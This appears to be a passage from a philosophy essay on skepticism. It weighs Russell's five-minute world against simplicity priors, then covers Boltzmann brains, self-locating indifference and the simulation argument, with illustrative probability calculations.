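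Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* applies this prior to entire universes. Our history so far is regular, so a relatively short program could have produced it from the laws of physics and a list of the chance events. Many other programs would produce the same history so far, but most of them are very long. Schmidhuber concludes that a short one is probably running our universe, and that we may hope the universe will stay regular. This counts against the jam world, whose program must also specify the date of the change and how to make jam.

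The five-minute world seems to need a very long program. If the program listed the state of every particle five minutes ago, it would contain at least one bit for each particle. In *Does God So Love the Multiverse?* (2008), the physicist Don Page makes a similar point about the extreme theory that nothing exists except your present experience. That theory would predict your experience with certainty, but it would have to list every detail, so it would be highly complex and extremely implausible.

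A much shorter program could specify the copied records by computing the ordinary history from the beginning, discarding everything up to five minutes ago, and letting the world start there. This program is the ordinary program with an addition, so the copying hypothesis is more complex than the ordinary one by the length of that addition.

### An illustrative calculation

These figures are only illustrative. Suppose the shortest program for an ordinary history has *L* bits. To turn it into a recent-creation program, we add an instruction to begin partway through, which takes *k* bits, and the second at which to begin. The universe is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so naming one of those seconds takes about 59 bits. The new program has *L* + *k* + 59 bits, and its weight is 2^−(*k* + 59) times that of the ordinary program. *L* cancels, so we don't need to know how complex our universe is.

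A 59-bit penalty makes each copy more than 10¹⁷ times less credible than the ordinary world, even before we count the instruction. But there are about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ copies, one for each second, and their number cancels the penalty for naming the starting second. Together, the copies weigh about 2⁻ᵏ times as much as the ordinary world. Smaller units of time don't change this, because naming the start to the nearest microsecond takes another 20 bits but allows about a million times as many starts.

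Most of these starts are not recent. A week has 604,800 seconds, so starts in the last week make up about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² of the total. Even if you were certain that the world began partway through its apparent history, the chance that it began in the last 5,000 years, roughly the period of written history, would be about one in 2.8 million.

The table gives the combined weight of the copies for three lengths of the instruction, relative to an ordinary world with a weight of 1.

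| Length of the instruction (*k*) | Began at any moment after the Big Bang | Began within the last week | Began within the last five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 20 bits | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 30 bits | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻²⁵ |

If these figures were right, the probability of recent creation would be negligible. But they depend on the length of the instruction and on the assumption that every starting second can be specified with a description of the same length.

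### What the invariance theorem fixes

The length of the instruction depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. If two languages can each express any computation, you can write an interpreter for one in the other. Any program in the first language then works in the second once you put the interpreter in front of it. So for every object *x*,

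K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*,

where K_A and K_B are its description lengths in languages A and B, and *c* is the length of the interpreter. The constant *c* is the same for every object.

For very long descriptions, *c* hardly matters. In any two languages, for example, a million random characters are more complex than a million *a*'s, unless the interpreter is enormous. But the theorem doesn't limit *c*, which could easily be thousands of bits. An ordinary world and a copy differ by only *k* + 59 bits, so a change of language could reverse which of the two is simpler.

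A skeptic could design such a language by letting the one-bit program "0" produce a world that began five minutes ago with our records, and letting "1" followed by any program in an ordinary language do what that program does. This language can express any computation, so the theorem applies to it. But in it the five-minute world is 1 bit long, and the ordinary world is *L* + 1 bits long.

Nobody would choose this language without already favoring the five-minute world, but rejecting it for that reason requires a view about which languages are reasonable. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be recast as a preference for simplicity by using a code that gives the shortest names to whatever the prior favors. Page mentions the physicist David Deutsch's related worry that what counts as simple depends on background knowledge, which itself depends on the laws of physics. The online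 post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists whether complexity is subjective as one of its open problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on an absolute notion of simplicity. They measure the length of a program from your "information vantage point", which includes everything you already have access to. They prove that no other method can predict your data much better than this prior does, unless that method's code contains information about the data that you lack. This is a good reason to use the prior for prediction, but it gives no reason to think the copying hypothesis is false, because someone who believes that hypothesis makes the same predictions as everyone else.

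We could perhaps use Lewis's natural properties to choose a language, since a basic instruction for the five-minute world is about as unnatural as "gappened". But no one has constructed a programming language from natural properties, so we can't measure *k* this way.

### Naming the start more cheaply

The figure of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² depends on assigning 59 bits to every second. Description length doesn't justify this, because small numbers usually have shorter descriptions than large ones. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a code that writes a number in binary, preceded by one zero for each binary digit after the first, so 1 takes 1 bit and 300 takes 17.

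If we use this code to say how many seconds ago the world began, a start five minutes (300 seconds) ago takes 17 bits instead of 59. Half the total weight goes to the hypothesis that the world began one second ago, and more than 99.999% goes to starts within the last week. Jaynes's rule instead gives equal credence to ranges with equal ratios. If we use it and count back from the present to the Big Bang, starts within the last week get about a third of the weight.

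A program for the universe can't count back from the present unless it specifies which moment is now, because neither the laws of physics nor the initial conditions specify it. That alone would add about 59 bits to the program. But any hypothesis that predicts your experience has to include who you are and what time it is, so the ordinary hypothesis needs this information too. The recent-creation hypothesis could then refer back to the present without adding those bits again.

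Both ways of counting seem defensible, and choosing between them is like choosing between the length and the volume of van Fraassen's cubes. If we count from the Big Bang, a start within the last week is penalized by a factor of about 7 × 10¹¹ before we count the instruction. If we count from the present, nearly the whole penalty comes from the instruction, and a 10-bit instruction would make such a start only about a thousand times less credible than an ordinary history.

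### Simple deceptions and long lists

A simplicity prior counts against a skeptical scenario only if the scenario is more complex than the ordinary world. In *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), Eddy Keming Chen thinks this is true of demons, vats and dreams, because detailed theories of them need extra material to produce the deception. But he doesn't think complexity counts against a rival theory on which our orderly surroundings are a chance fluctuation, so a low credence in it would need some other justification. He suggests that another hypothesis, which includes the specific figure of 500 years, might deserve a low credence simply because it resembles grue.

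Some worlds that contain deceived people may be simpler than ours. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. A short program could print the whole library, although directions to any one book would be about as long as the book. Similarly, a short program could run all possible programs, and so produce our world along with its recent-creation copies. This collection of worlds might have a shorter description than our world alone. But the description would also have to specify which inhabitant you are, and that could add more length than was saved.

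The total weight of skeptical hypotheses also depends on how many kinds of deception there are. All the programs that begin with a given *k*-bit instruction together weigh at most 2⁻ᵏ as much as the programs that could follow it. If one instruction covers every possible starting time, adding more starting times can't raise the total above this limit. But there are many kinds of deception, and each needs its own instruction. The world could begin late, exist only within a hundred miles of you, or omit other people's experiences. If a hundred such instructions took 15 bits each, their combined weight would be about 0.3% of the ordinary world's.

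### Wu's lower bound

Wu uses description length to show that no scenario you can think of is arbitrarily improbable. His prior in effect combines Huemer's two arguments. He gives a probability of 2⁻ⁿ to our universe having a description length of *n* bits, so that probability falls with complexity, then divides it equally among the universes of that length. There are at most 2ⁿ of these, so each gets at least 2⁻²ⁿ, which he treats as the exact figure. On this prior each extra bit divides the probability by four instead of two. If every starting second takes the same number of bits to name, as before, the combined probability of the starts within the last week drops from 1.4 × 10⁻¹² to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ times that of the ordinary world, again leaving out the instruction.

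In Wu's example of an absurd scenario, the universe was created by a slimy green goddess called Beatriz, who has three eyes, 17 horns and an 18-digit favorite number. After we die, she sends us to a field where the number of dandelions depends on how many Cheetos we ate. Adding details to such a story can make it only so complex, and so only so improbable, because a program can specify any story you have thought of by computing the ordinary universe, finding you at the moment you thought of it, and making your thought come true.

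Wu estimates that it takes 60 bits to specify a particular second, 80 to pick out the sun from about 10²⁴ stars, and 35 to pick out one human. The total is 175 bits, which he rounds up to 200. So any scenario you can think of takes at most 200 more bits to describe than the ordinary world, and is at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹) times as probable. If we instead gave each universe with an n-bit description a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the bound would be 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

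The estimate leaves only 25 bits for the part of the program that reads a thought from a brain and turns it into a universe, which would surely take more. But that part has the same length for every scenario, so there would still be a smaller lower bound on their probabilities. Wu calls 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ extremely tiny and doubts that it should affect anyone's everyday decisions. The bound limits how improbable a scenario can become as you add details to it, but it doesn't make any scenario worth worrying about.

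### Schwitzgebel's one percent

In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) arrives at a much larger figure. He has about a 1% credence that some radically skeptical scenario is true, one such scenario being that he came into existence only a few moments ago. He would accept anything around 0.1% to 1%, give or take a factor of ten.

He looks for positive reasons for doubt. With dreams, he begins with a 20% credence that he is wrong about what dreams are generally like. He thinks that if he is wrong, there is a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary experiences like sitting in his office. That gives a 4% credence that he often has such dreams, which he finds hard to square with a credence of 0.001% or less that he is dreaming now. He settles on about 0.1%. He gives a similar figure to being in a small or short-lived simulation, perhaps one that somebody started a few minutes ago with his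 memories in place. Another 0.1% or so goes to cosmological catastrophes, such as being a Boltzmann brain or a god's practice sketch. He also reserves a little for scenarios he hasn't thought of.

Schwitzgebel gives much less credence to scenarios that none of his other beliefs support. He gives less than 0.0001% to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night. Russell's five-minute world, which has no simulators and no creator, seems to belong in the same group. So Schwitzgebel's 1% isn't an estimate of that world's prior, and it doesn't conflict with a figure like 10⁻¹⁵.

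But his reasoning casts doubt on relying on such a figure. He repeatedly says he isn't confident enough in any philosophical argument against these scenarios to let it remove his doubts. Suppose you are 99% confident in the illustrative calculation, which gives recent creation a prior of 10⁻¹⁵, and you give the other 1% to methods on which its prior is 1 in 1,000. Your overall credence is then about 1 in 100,000, and it would barely change if the calculation gave 10⁻³⁰ instead.

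Someone who believes there is only one rational prior can object to this averaging. If the rational prior for recent creation is 10⁻¹⁵, then a person who arrives at 1 in 100,000 because of doubts about philosophy has made a mistake, however modest that answer seems. Very high confidence without evidence can be reasonable. Bradley thinks that, even before any arguments, we should be more than 99.99999% confident that the world doesn't consist entirely of a one-legged giant. But we can be much surer about the giant than about the length of an instruction in a language nobody has specified.

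The size of the credence also has practical consequences. Schwitzgebel describes a Sunday when he couldn't decide whether to read Borges or weed the garden. He values reading at 2 now and 1 later, and weeding at −1 now and 4 later, so each is worth 3. He thinks that if he is in a skeptical scenario, there is a 50% chance that the later benefits will never arrive. Reading would then be worth 2.5 on average and weeding 1. With a 1% credence in such scenarios, reading is ahead by 0.015, so he reads. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, reading would still be ahead, but only by 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so even a very slight preference for weeding would outweigh it.

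## When science implies many deceived observers

Some skeptical scenarios have more support than Schwitzgebel's example of aliens putting his brain in a vat. According to some theories that cosmologists take seriously, the universe will eventually contain so many Boltzmann brains that most observers whose experiences match yours will be among them. Anyone who trusts these theories seems to have scientific evidence that they are deceived, and it isn't obvious that a low prior can outweigh it.

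### How chance could make a brain

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same on a large scale. Air spread evenly through a room has high entropy because a vast number of arrangements of its molecules look like that, and air crowded into one corner has low entropy. After a system reaches its highest entropy, a state called equilibrium, its particles keep moving and occasionally fall into a more orderly arrangement by chance. Small fluctuations of this kind are much more common than large ones. The chance that ten particular molecules are all in the left half of the room is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, while for a hundred molecules it is about one in 10³⁰. In general, the probability of a fluctuation shrinks exponentially with the amount by which it lowers entropy.

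The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the whole observable universe began as such a fluctuation. As Jones and Müller (2024) recount in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Arthur Eddington later pointed out that the same reasoning applies to smaller fluctuations. A fluctuation just large enough to produce one observer with one coherent thought is exponentially more probable than one large enough to produce a universe. Albrecht and Sorbo developed the argument and held that some modern models predict exponentially more of these brief observers, called Boltzmann brains, than ordinary observers, whose memories come from a real history.

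Pittard's *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* explains how science could imply that there are many deceived observers. Nearly all brains so far have been ordinary ones. But the universe will run down into equilibrium and ordinary life will end, and if the universe then lasts long enough, brains will keep forming by chance. Suppose a duplicate of your brain in its present state forms once every *T* years on average. However large *T* is, in an endless future the number of duplicates grows without limit, while the number of ordinary people in that state probably stays at one. ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, arguably has this consequence.

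A duplicate of your brain would share your experiences only if experience depends on nothing outside the brain. If you deny that experience depends only on the brain, you must accept that it is directly sensitive to your past or your surroundings, which Pittard considers a strange sort of causation.

### From counting to credence

To get from numbers to a credence, we need self-locating indifference, the rule that you should divide credence equally among all observers whose experiences match yours. If N_B and N_O are the numbers of Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers with exactly your present experience, then

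P(you are a Boltzmann brain | the cosmology is true) = N_B / (N_B + N_O).

With 999 Boltzmann brains and one ordinary observer, the fraction of observers who are Boltzmann brains is 0.999. If you are 20% confident in a cosmology with a million Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer, and 80% confident in one without any Boltzmann brains, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be almost 20%.

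This rule divides credence among positions in a single world, so the argument against giving all possible worlds equal credence doesn't refute it. The philosopher David Builes, whose formulation Pittard uses, points out that a world contains the same things whichever position in it you occupy. The world's simplicity therefore can't favor one position over another, and simplicity was much of our case against the five-minute world.

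Most Boltzmann brains wouldn't have orderly experiences, just as most of Huemer's random images looked like static. Page (2017) argues in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that conventional Bayesian reasoning can rule out theories dominated by such brains. Suppose that every ordinary observer has orderly experiences but only one Boltzmann brain in 10²⁰ does. In a universe made up almost entirely of Boltzmann brains, a random observer has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of having orderly experiences, so your orderly experiences are strong evidence that you don't live in such a universe. We used similar reasoning against a world created with random records.

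But this calculation treats you as a random draw from all observers. If you instead ask how probable it is that somebody, somewhere, has your experiences, the probability is as high in a universe full of Boltzmann brains as in any other, because with enough brains somebody will have them. Carroll (2017) argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that no choice of probability distribution over observers removes the problem, because the problem comes from fluctuations that are locally identical to ordinary observers.

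### Why records need a low-entropy past

A similar difficulty arises about the past, whatever happens in the far future. Boltzmann explained why entropy rises by giving equal probability to every microscopic arrangement that fits what we observe. Most of those arrangements develop toward higher entropy. But almost every set of fundamental laws that physicists have proposed since Newton is time-symmetric, which means that if the laws permit a sequence of events, they also permit it in reverse. So most of the arrangements that fit the present also came from higher entropy. If you see a half-melted ice cube in a glass, Boltzmann's method implies that the glass will probably hold only water in an hour, but also that it probably held only water an hour ago and the ice formed by chance. The same reasoning implies that fossils, photographs and memories probably formed by chance too.

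The usual remedy is the Past Hypothesis, the philosopher David Albert's name for the claim that the universe began in a particular kind of state with very low entropy. If we spread our credence only over arrangements that could have developed from such a state, the ice cube was probably larger an hour ago and the fossils probably came from animals. We rely on something like this assumption whenever we infer an event from a record of it, so records alone can't justify it.

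In *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, Dogramaci (2026) agrees that any justification must be at least partly *a priori*. The rival he takes most seriously is Chen's hypothesis that we live in a "Boltzmann bubble", an orderly region that arose by chance fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. On this hypothesis, you really have hands and have been in the room for more than five minutes, but there were never any dinosaurs. Chen designed the hypothesis to fit our evidence as well as the Past Hypothesis does.

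We could reply that the Past Hypothesis is simpler. Dogramaci objects that simplicity would then also support a mirror-image Future Hypothesis, on which the universe will be as orderly 14 billion years from now as it was 14 billion years ago. If that hypothesis is true, adults will shrink into children and omelets will turn back into eggs. He imagines pool balls rolling on a frictionless table, most of them on one side. You would infer that someone racked them and then broke them weakly, but under time-symmetric laws they could equally be on their way into a neat rack. If a past low-entropy state deserves a high prior because it is simple and accounts for the pattern, so does a future one.

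One objection is that we have watched ice melt, which the Past Hypothesis predicts better than the Future Hypothesis does. Dogramaci concedes this but notes that the two hypotheses are compatible, so we have to choose between the Past Hypothesis with the Future Hypothesis and the Past Hypothesis without it. Both options fit what we have seen. If the Past Hypothesis is better than the bubble because it puts low entropy at more times, then adding the Future Hypothesis should improve it for the same reason.

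The Past Hypothesis may be preferable for a different reason. A short condition on the beginning, together with the laws, could account for all the order we see. If we judge accounts by description length, adding a condition on the end makes this one worse, because it becomes longer and explains nothing more. Dogramaci considers a related idea, that we should give less credence to worlds in which the trend of entropy reverses, but observes that nobody has adequately developed it. He would rather give up time-symmetric laws, though he is uneasy about drawing a conclusion in physics from the need to avoid skepticism.

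### Beliefs that undermine themselves

Anyone who concludes from cosmology that they are a Boltzmann brain must also conclude that they never learned any cosmology. Such a belief is cognitively unstable, meaning that accepting it removes the reasons for accepting it. Carroll says that theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, explain the circularity. The laws of physics relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another, so to infer them from present data we have to assume that our records of the past are reliable. That assumption implies that we aren't Boltzmann brains, whose records are worthless, and without it we have no reason to believe the laws or to expect Boltzmann brains. They compare the argument to a murder trial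 in which the court sees a video that incriminates Bob but not a second one that clears him.

This removes the standard reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that you aren't one. It also fails against the bubble scenario. Albert had made a similar argument for the Past Hypothesis, and Dogramaci replies that a bubble could reach back a few centuries, far enough for all the experiments behind the known laws to have really happened. You could then trust physics and still doubt that dinosaurs existed.

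Carroll also proposes that we set the prior of cognitively unstable theories to zero, or very close to it. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, objects that the policy would naturally extend to other deceived creatures, such as simulated people, and that we might be able to control whether those exist. Suppose we build a device that will create many of them if and only if a nuclear war starts. Say the chance of war is 10%, and the policy makes worlds with many deceived creatures a billion times less credible. Under the policy, our credence in war should fall from 0.1 to about 10⁻¹⁰ once the device is running. Either we would have found a remarkably easy way to prevent war, or something would mysteriously thwart every attempt to build the device. We could instead penalize every world in which such creatures might come to exist, but then we would rule out many worlds in which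 nobody is deceived.

Elga calls this worry far from decisive, but it seems to count heavily against Carroll's proposal, because connecting a device to an event shouldn't make the event less likely. The problem comes from penalizing a world for containing deceived people. If you penalize only the possibility that you are one of them, the chance of war stays at 10%.

### Evidence that something is wrong

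Elga also doubts that beliefs like these have to be unstable. He imagines that you swallow a pill and then read the bottle's label, which seems to say that the drug is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have no reason to trust your reading of it, so the belief seems to undermine itself.

A calculation shows that it doesn't. Suppose the label is correct and your reading of it is either accurate or random. Your reading is certain to be random if you took Labelscramble, and has a one-in-a-million chance of being random if you took something else. If you took another pill, an accurate reading would show that pill's name, so you could see "Labelscramble" only in a random reading. Random readings are equally likely to produce that word whichever pill you took, so you are a million times as likely to see it if you took Labelscramble.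 If the odds that you took Labelscramble began at 1 to 1,000, they are now 1,000 to 1. You can consistently believe that you took the drug and that you are hallucinating the label, because your evidence is how the label looks to you, not what is printed on it. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), Elga suggests that the threat of instability from Boltzmann brains is also an illusion.

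Elga doesn't conclude that you should think you are a Boltzmann brain. In a more realistic version of the pill case, the bottle might also be mislabeled, or the drug might not work as advertised. You would become confident that something fishy was going on without being confident of any one explanation. Evidence for Boltzmann brains might similarly raise your credence that you are the victim of a conspiracy, a simulation or a hallucination, and only slightly raise your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain. Elga finds this conclusion almost as crazy as the original one. He also doubts that we can say what credences anyone would have after setting aside their trust in nearly all their memories.

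Pittard builds a new skeptical argument on this idea. Suppose cosmologists appear to agree on a well-supported theory that predicts that the vast majority of your duplicates are Boltzmann brains. If they are right, self-locating indifference implies that you are probably one of the brains. If the agreement is an illusion, you are badly deceived in some other way. To avoid skepticism, you have to say that the cosmologists really agree but are mistaken, which gets harder to believe as the evidence appears to get stronger.

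Pittard uses an example about coins to answer the objection that skeptical scenarios have negligible priors. He imagines gathering a hundred coins from shops, sofas and fountains, then flipping each once, alone in the woods. Every one lands tails. The probability of this happening by luck is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Suppose your prior for being in a vivid dream or some similar deception is 10⁻¹⁵, and that one such deception in a thousand would include a result like this. The product is 10⁻¹⁸, so deception is about a trillion times more probable than luck. You might suspect a trickster with control over the coins instead, but Pittard thinks that may be more far-fetched than a dream. A low prior therefore doesn't guarantee a low posterior. Evidence never favors Russell's five-minute world over the ordinary hypothesis, however, because it is always equally likely under both.

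Pittard concedes that cosmology is currently too unsettled to create much pressure of this kind. Even if the evidence grew, someone could deny that randomly formed brains would have experiences like ours, or suppose that God will end the universe before they form. The philosopher Bradley Monton has used Boltzmann brains in an argument for God.

### An attempt to reduce indifference to absurdity

If you reject self-locating indifference, you could believe that the universe will be full of Boltzmann brains and remain confident that you aren't one. Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield defended this position in 2025, and Pittard examines their argument that indifference has absurd consequences.

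Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of the brains with your total evidence E are Boltzmann brains. By self-locating indifference, you are more likely to be a Boltzmann brain if H is true than if it is false. It follows that H is more probable if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary observer. Dogramaci and Schoenfield add that a Boltzmann brain's experiences are random and so can't support H, which was improbable to begin with. They infer that H has a probability below 1/2 if you are a Boltzmann brain with evidence E. So it must also be below 1/2 if you are an ordinary observer, even one whose senses and memory are perfectly reliable. This is absurd, because such a person could examine a large sample of brains and find that they were all Boltzmann brains.

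Pittard replies that the premise about Boltzmann brains fails for just this kind of evidence. He imagines a machine that takes a random sample of 1,000 brains with orderly experiences and displays how many are Boltzmann brains. You see it display 1,000. Suppose ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains by 1,000 to 1. The chance of drawing such a sample is then less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so a reliable observer would almost never see that number. A Boltzmann brain that hallucinates the display is as likely to see 1,000 as any other number from 0 to 1,000. So if any brain has this evidence, it is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, and H is true even though Boltzmann brains are rare. Dogramaci and Schoenfield wrongly treat H as a claim about brains in general.

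This reply seems right, although when Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers by roughly 155 to 1 up to 98,000 to 1, Pittard has to assume that few brains share the same total evidence. He has answered an objection to indifference, but the main argument for it is still Builes's point that nothing about a world favors one position in it over another.

### Schwarz's derivation

Schwarz rejects the rule for a different reason. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, he uses "Physics" for everything we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and "Boltzmann" for the hypothesis that he is a Boltzmann brain. He assumes that if Physics is true, a large number of Boltzmann brains probably share his experiences. Then he argues as follows:

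1. Physics entails that we live on a planet, so P(Physics | Boltzmann) = 0.
2. By self-locating indifference, P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high.
3. It follows that P(Physics) is low.

We must therefore either stop trusting our empirical methods or give up self-locating indifference, and Schwarz thinks we should clearly give up indifference.

The first two lines imply something stronger than the third. If Physics and Boltzmann can't both be true, then P(Boltzmann | Physics) is zero whenever P(Physics) is above zero, so both lines can hold only if P(Physics) is exactly zero. The second line is the doubtful one. Once you suppose that you live on a planet, Boltzmann brains are no longer among the observers you might be, however many there are, so under the indifference rule you should give no credence to being one. A defender of the rule can accept the first line and reject the second.

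Suppose instead that Physics includes only the cosmology, which we can call C: the universe lasts a very long time, and Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber the ordinary observers who share their experiences. A Boltzmann brain could live in such a universe, so P(C | Boltzmann) isn't zero. It is probably high, since that is where you would expect to find most Boltzmann brains. The first line is now false and the second is true. Writing *f* for N_B / (N_B + N_O), we get

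P(Boltzmann) ≥ P(Boltzmann and C) = *f* × P(C), and so P(C) ≤ P(Boltzmann) / *f*.

If your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain is 10⁻¹⁵ and *f* is nearly 1, your credence in C can't be higher than about 10⁻¹⁵, whatever astronomers discover. So a weaker version of the derivation still works, and it shows that you can't accept self-locating indifference, give negligible credence to being a Boltzmann brain, and still take the cosmology seriously. Carroll would give up the cosmology and Schwarz would give up indifference, and the inequality is consistent with either choice.

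The example of Elga's device supports Schwarz's view. Suppose the device would create many duplicates of you in your present state. If you accept indifference but are sure that you aren't deceived, then by the inequality you must also be sure that there will be no war. You could avoid this conclusion by admitting that you might be one of the duplicates, but then you would no longer be sure that you aren't deceived.

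Indifference also interferes with learning, much as equal credence in all worlds did. Most of your duplicates are Boltzmann brains about to dissolve, so if you are equally likely to be any of them, you should expect your experiences to fall apart within a second. When they don't, you still can't conclude that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, because Boltzmann brains also vastly outnumber the ordinary people who have your new experiences, including the memory of having just survived.

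Schwarz rejects indifference because he thinks skeptical scenarios deserve negligible credence from the start. Deceived and undeceived observers can live in the same world, so he says we shouldn't be indifferent between all the positions in it that fit our evidence. This answers Builes, because two positions in the same world can differ in whether an observer's experiences there match their surroundings. But it assumes that this difference matters, which someone who accepts indifference will deny.

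### Induction instead of counting

McQueen and Müller (2026) wrote *Realism about the external world* as an adversarial collaboration to work out their disagreement about whether counting observers should matter at all. Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, the view that the basic things in reality are "self states". Each self state is a pattern of information that includes all of an observer's experiences and memories at one moment, even the unconscious ones. On this view, the physical world is only a regularity in how these states follow one another.

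On this view, you are the pattern that an ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain share. Müller compares asking which one you are to asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right. You can still ask what you will experience next. If your current state is *x*, the probability of new data *y* comes from a version of the universal prior, which favors continuations that a short program could produce from *x*. Another ordinary day is such a continuation, unlike a sudden blaze of radiation as everything disintegrates. Müller concludes that you should expect the ordinary day however many Boltzmann brains there are, and that cosmologists can't reject a theory for predicting too many of them.

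McQueen, who thinks there is a fundamental physical world, raises two objections. He asks what the probabilities are probabilities of if no lasting self passes from one state to the next. He also notes that a self state includes more than its owner is aware of. In one of Müller's own examples, an insect crawling toward the edge of a table carries traces of the edge in its nervous system, so its fall is predictable from its self state. Perhaps a Boltzmann brain also carries traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration just as predictable.

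Müller replies that the vast majority of Boltzmann brains are almost completely uncorrelated with their surroundings, because they arise from random fluctuations. This seems a good answer to the point about traces. But the two agree that Müller needs to say more about what the probabilities mean and how people should form expectations when they can't inspect their whole self state.

You can put induction before counting observers without accepting idealism. A hypothesis that predicts your experience has to specify who you are, and we can weight that specification by its description length too. A program could pick out one of your Boltzmann duplicates by locating you as an ordinary person, adding a *k*-bit instruction to find a matching fluctuation, and then naming which one. As with the starting seconds of the five-minute world, the extra bits needed to name each duplicate offset the number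 of duplicates. Together they weigh at most 2⁻ᵏ times as much as the ordinary position, whether there are a thousand of them or 10¹⁰⁰.

A program could also find duplicates by their coordinates in space and time, but this adds very little, because almost no location in the empty future contains a brain. As before, the calculation depends on the choice of programming language. Someone who accepts indifference will ask why a longer address should make a position less likely to be yours.

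### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, replaces Boltzmann brains with simulated people. In a simplified version that Schwarz discusses, we will probably create many simulated beings with experiences just like ours, so by self-locating indifference we are probably simulated ourselves. Schwarz finds this inference odd, because the simulated beings would live in the future and he knows that he doesn't. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the problem by starting from the claim that most beings with experiences like ours are simulated, whenever they live. He thinks this claim is somewhat probable, and concludes that it is somewhat probable that we are simulated.

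An ordinary skeptic describes a scenario that we can't rule out and leaves its prior open to argument. Bostrom instead starts from what we already believe about computers and brains, and argues that these beliefs leave three possibilities. Either most civilizations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like us, or most of those that can run them don't run many, or we are probably simulated.

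Showing that these are the only possibilities is harder than it looks. Strictly, indifference applies only to observers with exactly your experiences, and future historians are unlikely to reproduce the contents of your kitchen drawers. If you expect a trillion simulated people but none whose drawers match yours, you can tell that you aren't any of them. This seems too easy a way to rule out being simulated, and some writers on the argument have turned to a version that compares whole worlds. Suppose that there is one original population and nine simulated ones, and that exactly one of the ten includes someone whose drawers match yours. Before you have any evidence, that person is no more likely to be in the original population than in any of the others. So there are ten equally credible kinds of world, one for each population that could include that person, and your evidence fits them all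 equally well. You are simulated in nine of the ten, so you should be 90% confident that you are simulated.

This version applies the principle of indifference to worlds, but only to those with similar structures. That is much more reasonable than giving equal credence to all possible worlds, but we would have to decide which similarities count. Anyone who thinks that being in a simulation is less credible from the start can also deny that the ten kinds of world deserve equal credence. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on priors, as ordinary skepticism does, although it requires comparing only similar worlds.

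Chalmers also denies that most simulated people are deceived. In his view, the sentence "there are trees" is true as long as something plays the right causal role in relation to our experiences and to other things, and in a simulation something does. If he is right, we could be simulated and still know a great deal about trees, brains and computers. The simulation argument would then avoid the instability that affects the argument about Boltzmann brains.

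Schwarz isn't convinced, but he considers that, if it were right, our methods might be reliable about what exists and unreliable only in ruling things out, such as further layers of reality. He would still give low credence to being in a world with hidden layers, as he does to the ectoplasmic angels. Chalmers could answer that our ordinary methods already include indifference between simulated and unsimulated people with the same experiences, so evidence of many simulations is evidence of a hidden layer. Schwarz admits that believing the simulation hypothesis on these grounds may be neither unstable nor incoherent, though he doesn't find it plausible.

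If simulated people mostly aren't deceived, Schwarz's reason for rejecting indifference in the case of Boltzmann brains doesn't apply to them. Suppose you agree with Chalmers, and think there is a 10% chance that nearly everyone with your experiences is simulated. You should then give almost 10% credence to being simulated yourself, unless you think an extra layer of reality makes a position less credible even when the people in it are right about nearly everything.

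## Calculating the strength of the fine-tuning argument

Only priors can separate the five-minute world from the ordinary hypothesis, but the fine-tuning argument starts from a difference in likelihood. Its defenders hold that life-permitting constants are far less probable on the chance hypothesis than on the design hypothesis. If "life" stands for the claim that the constants permit life, Bayes' rule gives

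P(design | life) / P(chance | life) = [P(design) / P(chance)] × [P(life | design) / P(life | chance)].

Physics bears directly on only one of the four numbers on the right, P(life | chance). Physicists can calculate what the universe would be like if electrons were heavier or gravity stronger, and so work out which values permit life. To get a probability, they also need to know how likely each value was, and nobody can observe a sample of universes to find out. The two priors and P(life | design) rest entirely on judgment.

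The fact that the constants permit life can still be evidence, even though we already know it and nobody would be here to notice if it were false. In *The Argument from Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, the philosopher Roger White imagines that fifty riflemen fire at you and all miss. You couldn't have observed them hitting you, but you would still want to know why they missed. We should therefore assign the likelihoods as if we didn't know that we exist.

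### The cosmological constant

Einstein's equations for gravity contain a number, the cosmological constant, that affects how fast the expansion of the universe accelerates. Boyce (2026) explains in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument* that a much larger constant would have made the universe expand too fast for complex structures to form. If the constant were far below zero, the universe would have collapsed before they could form. The actual value is slightly above zero.

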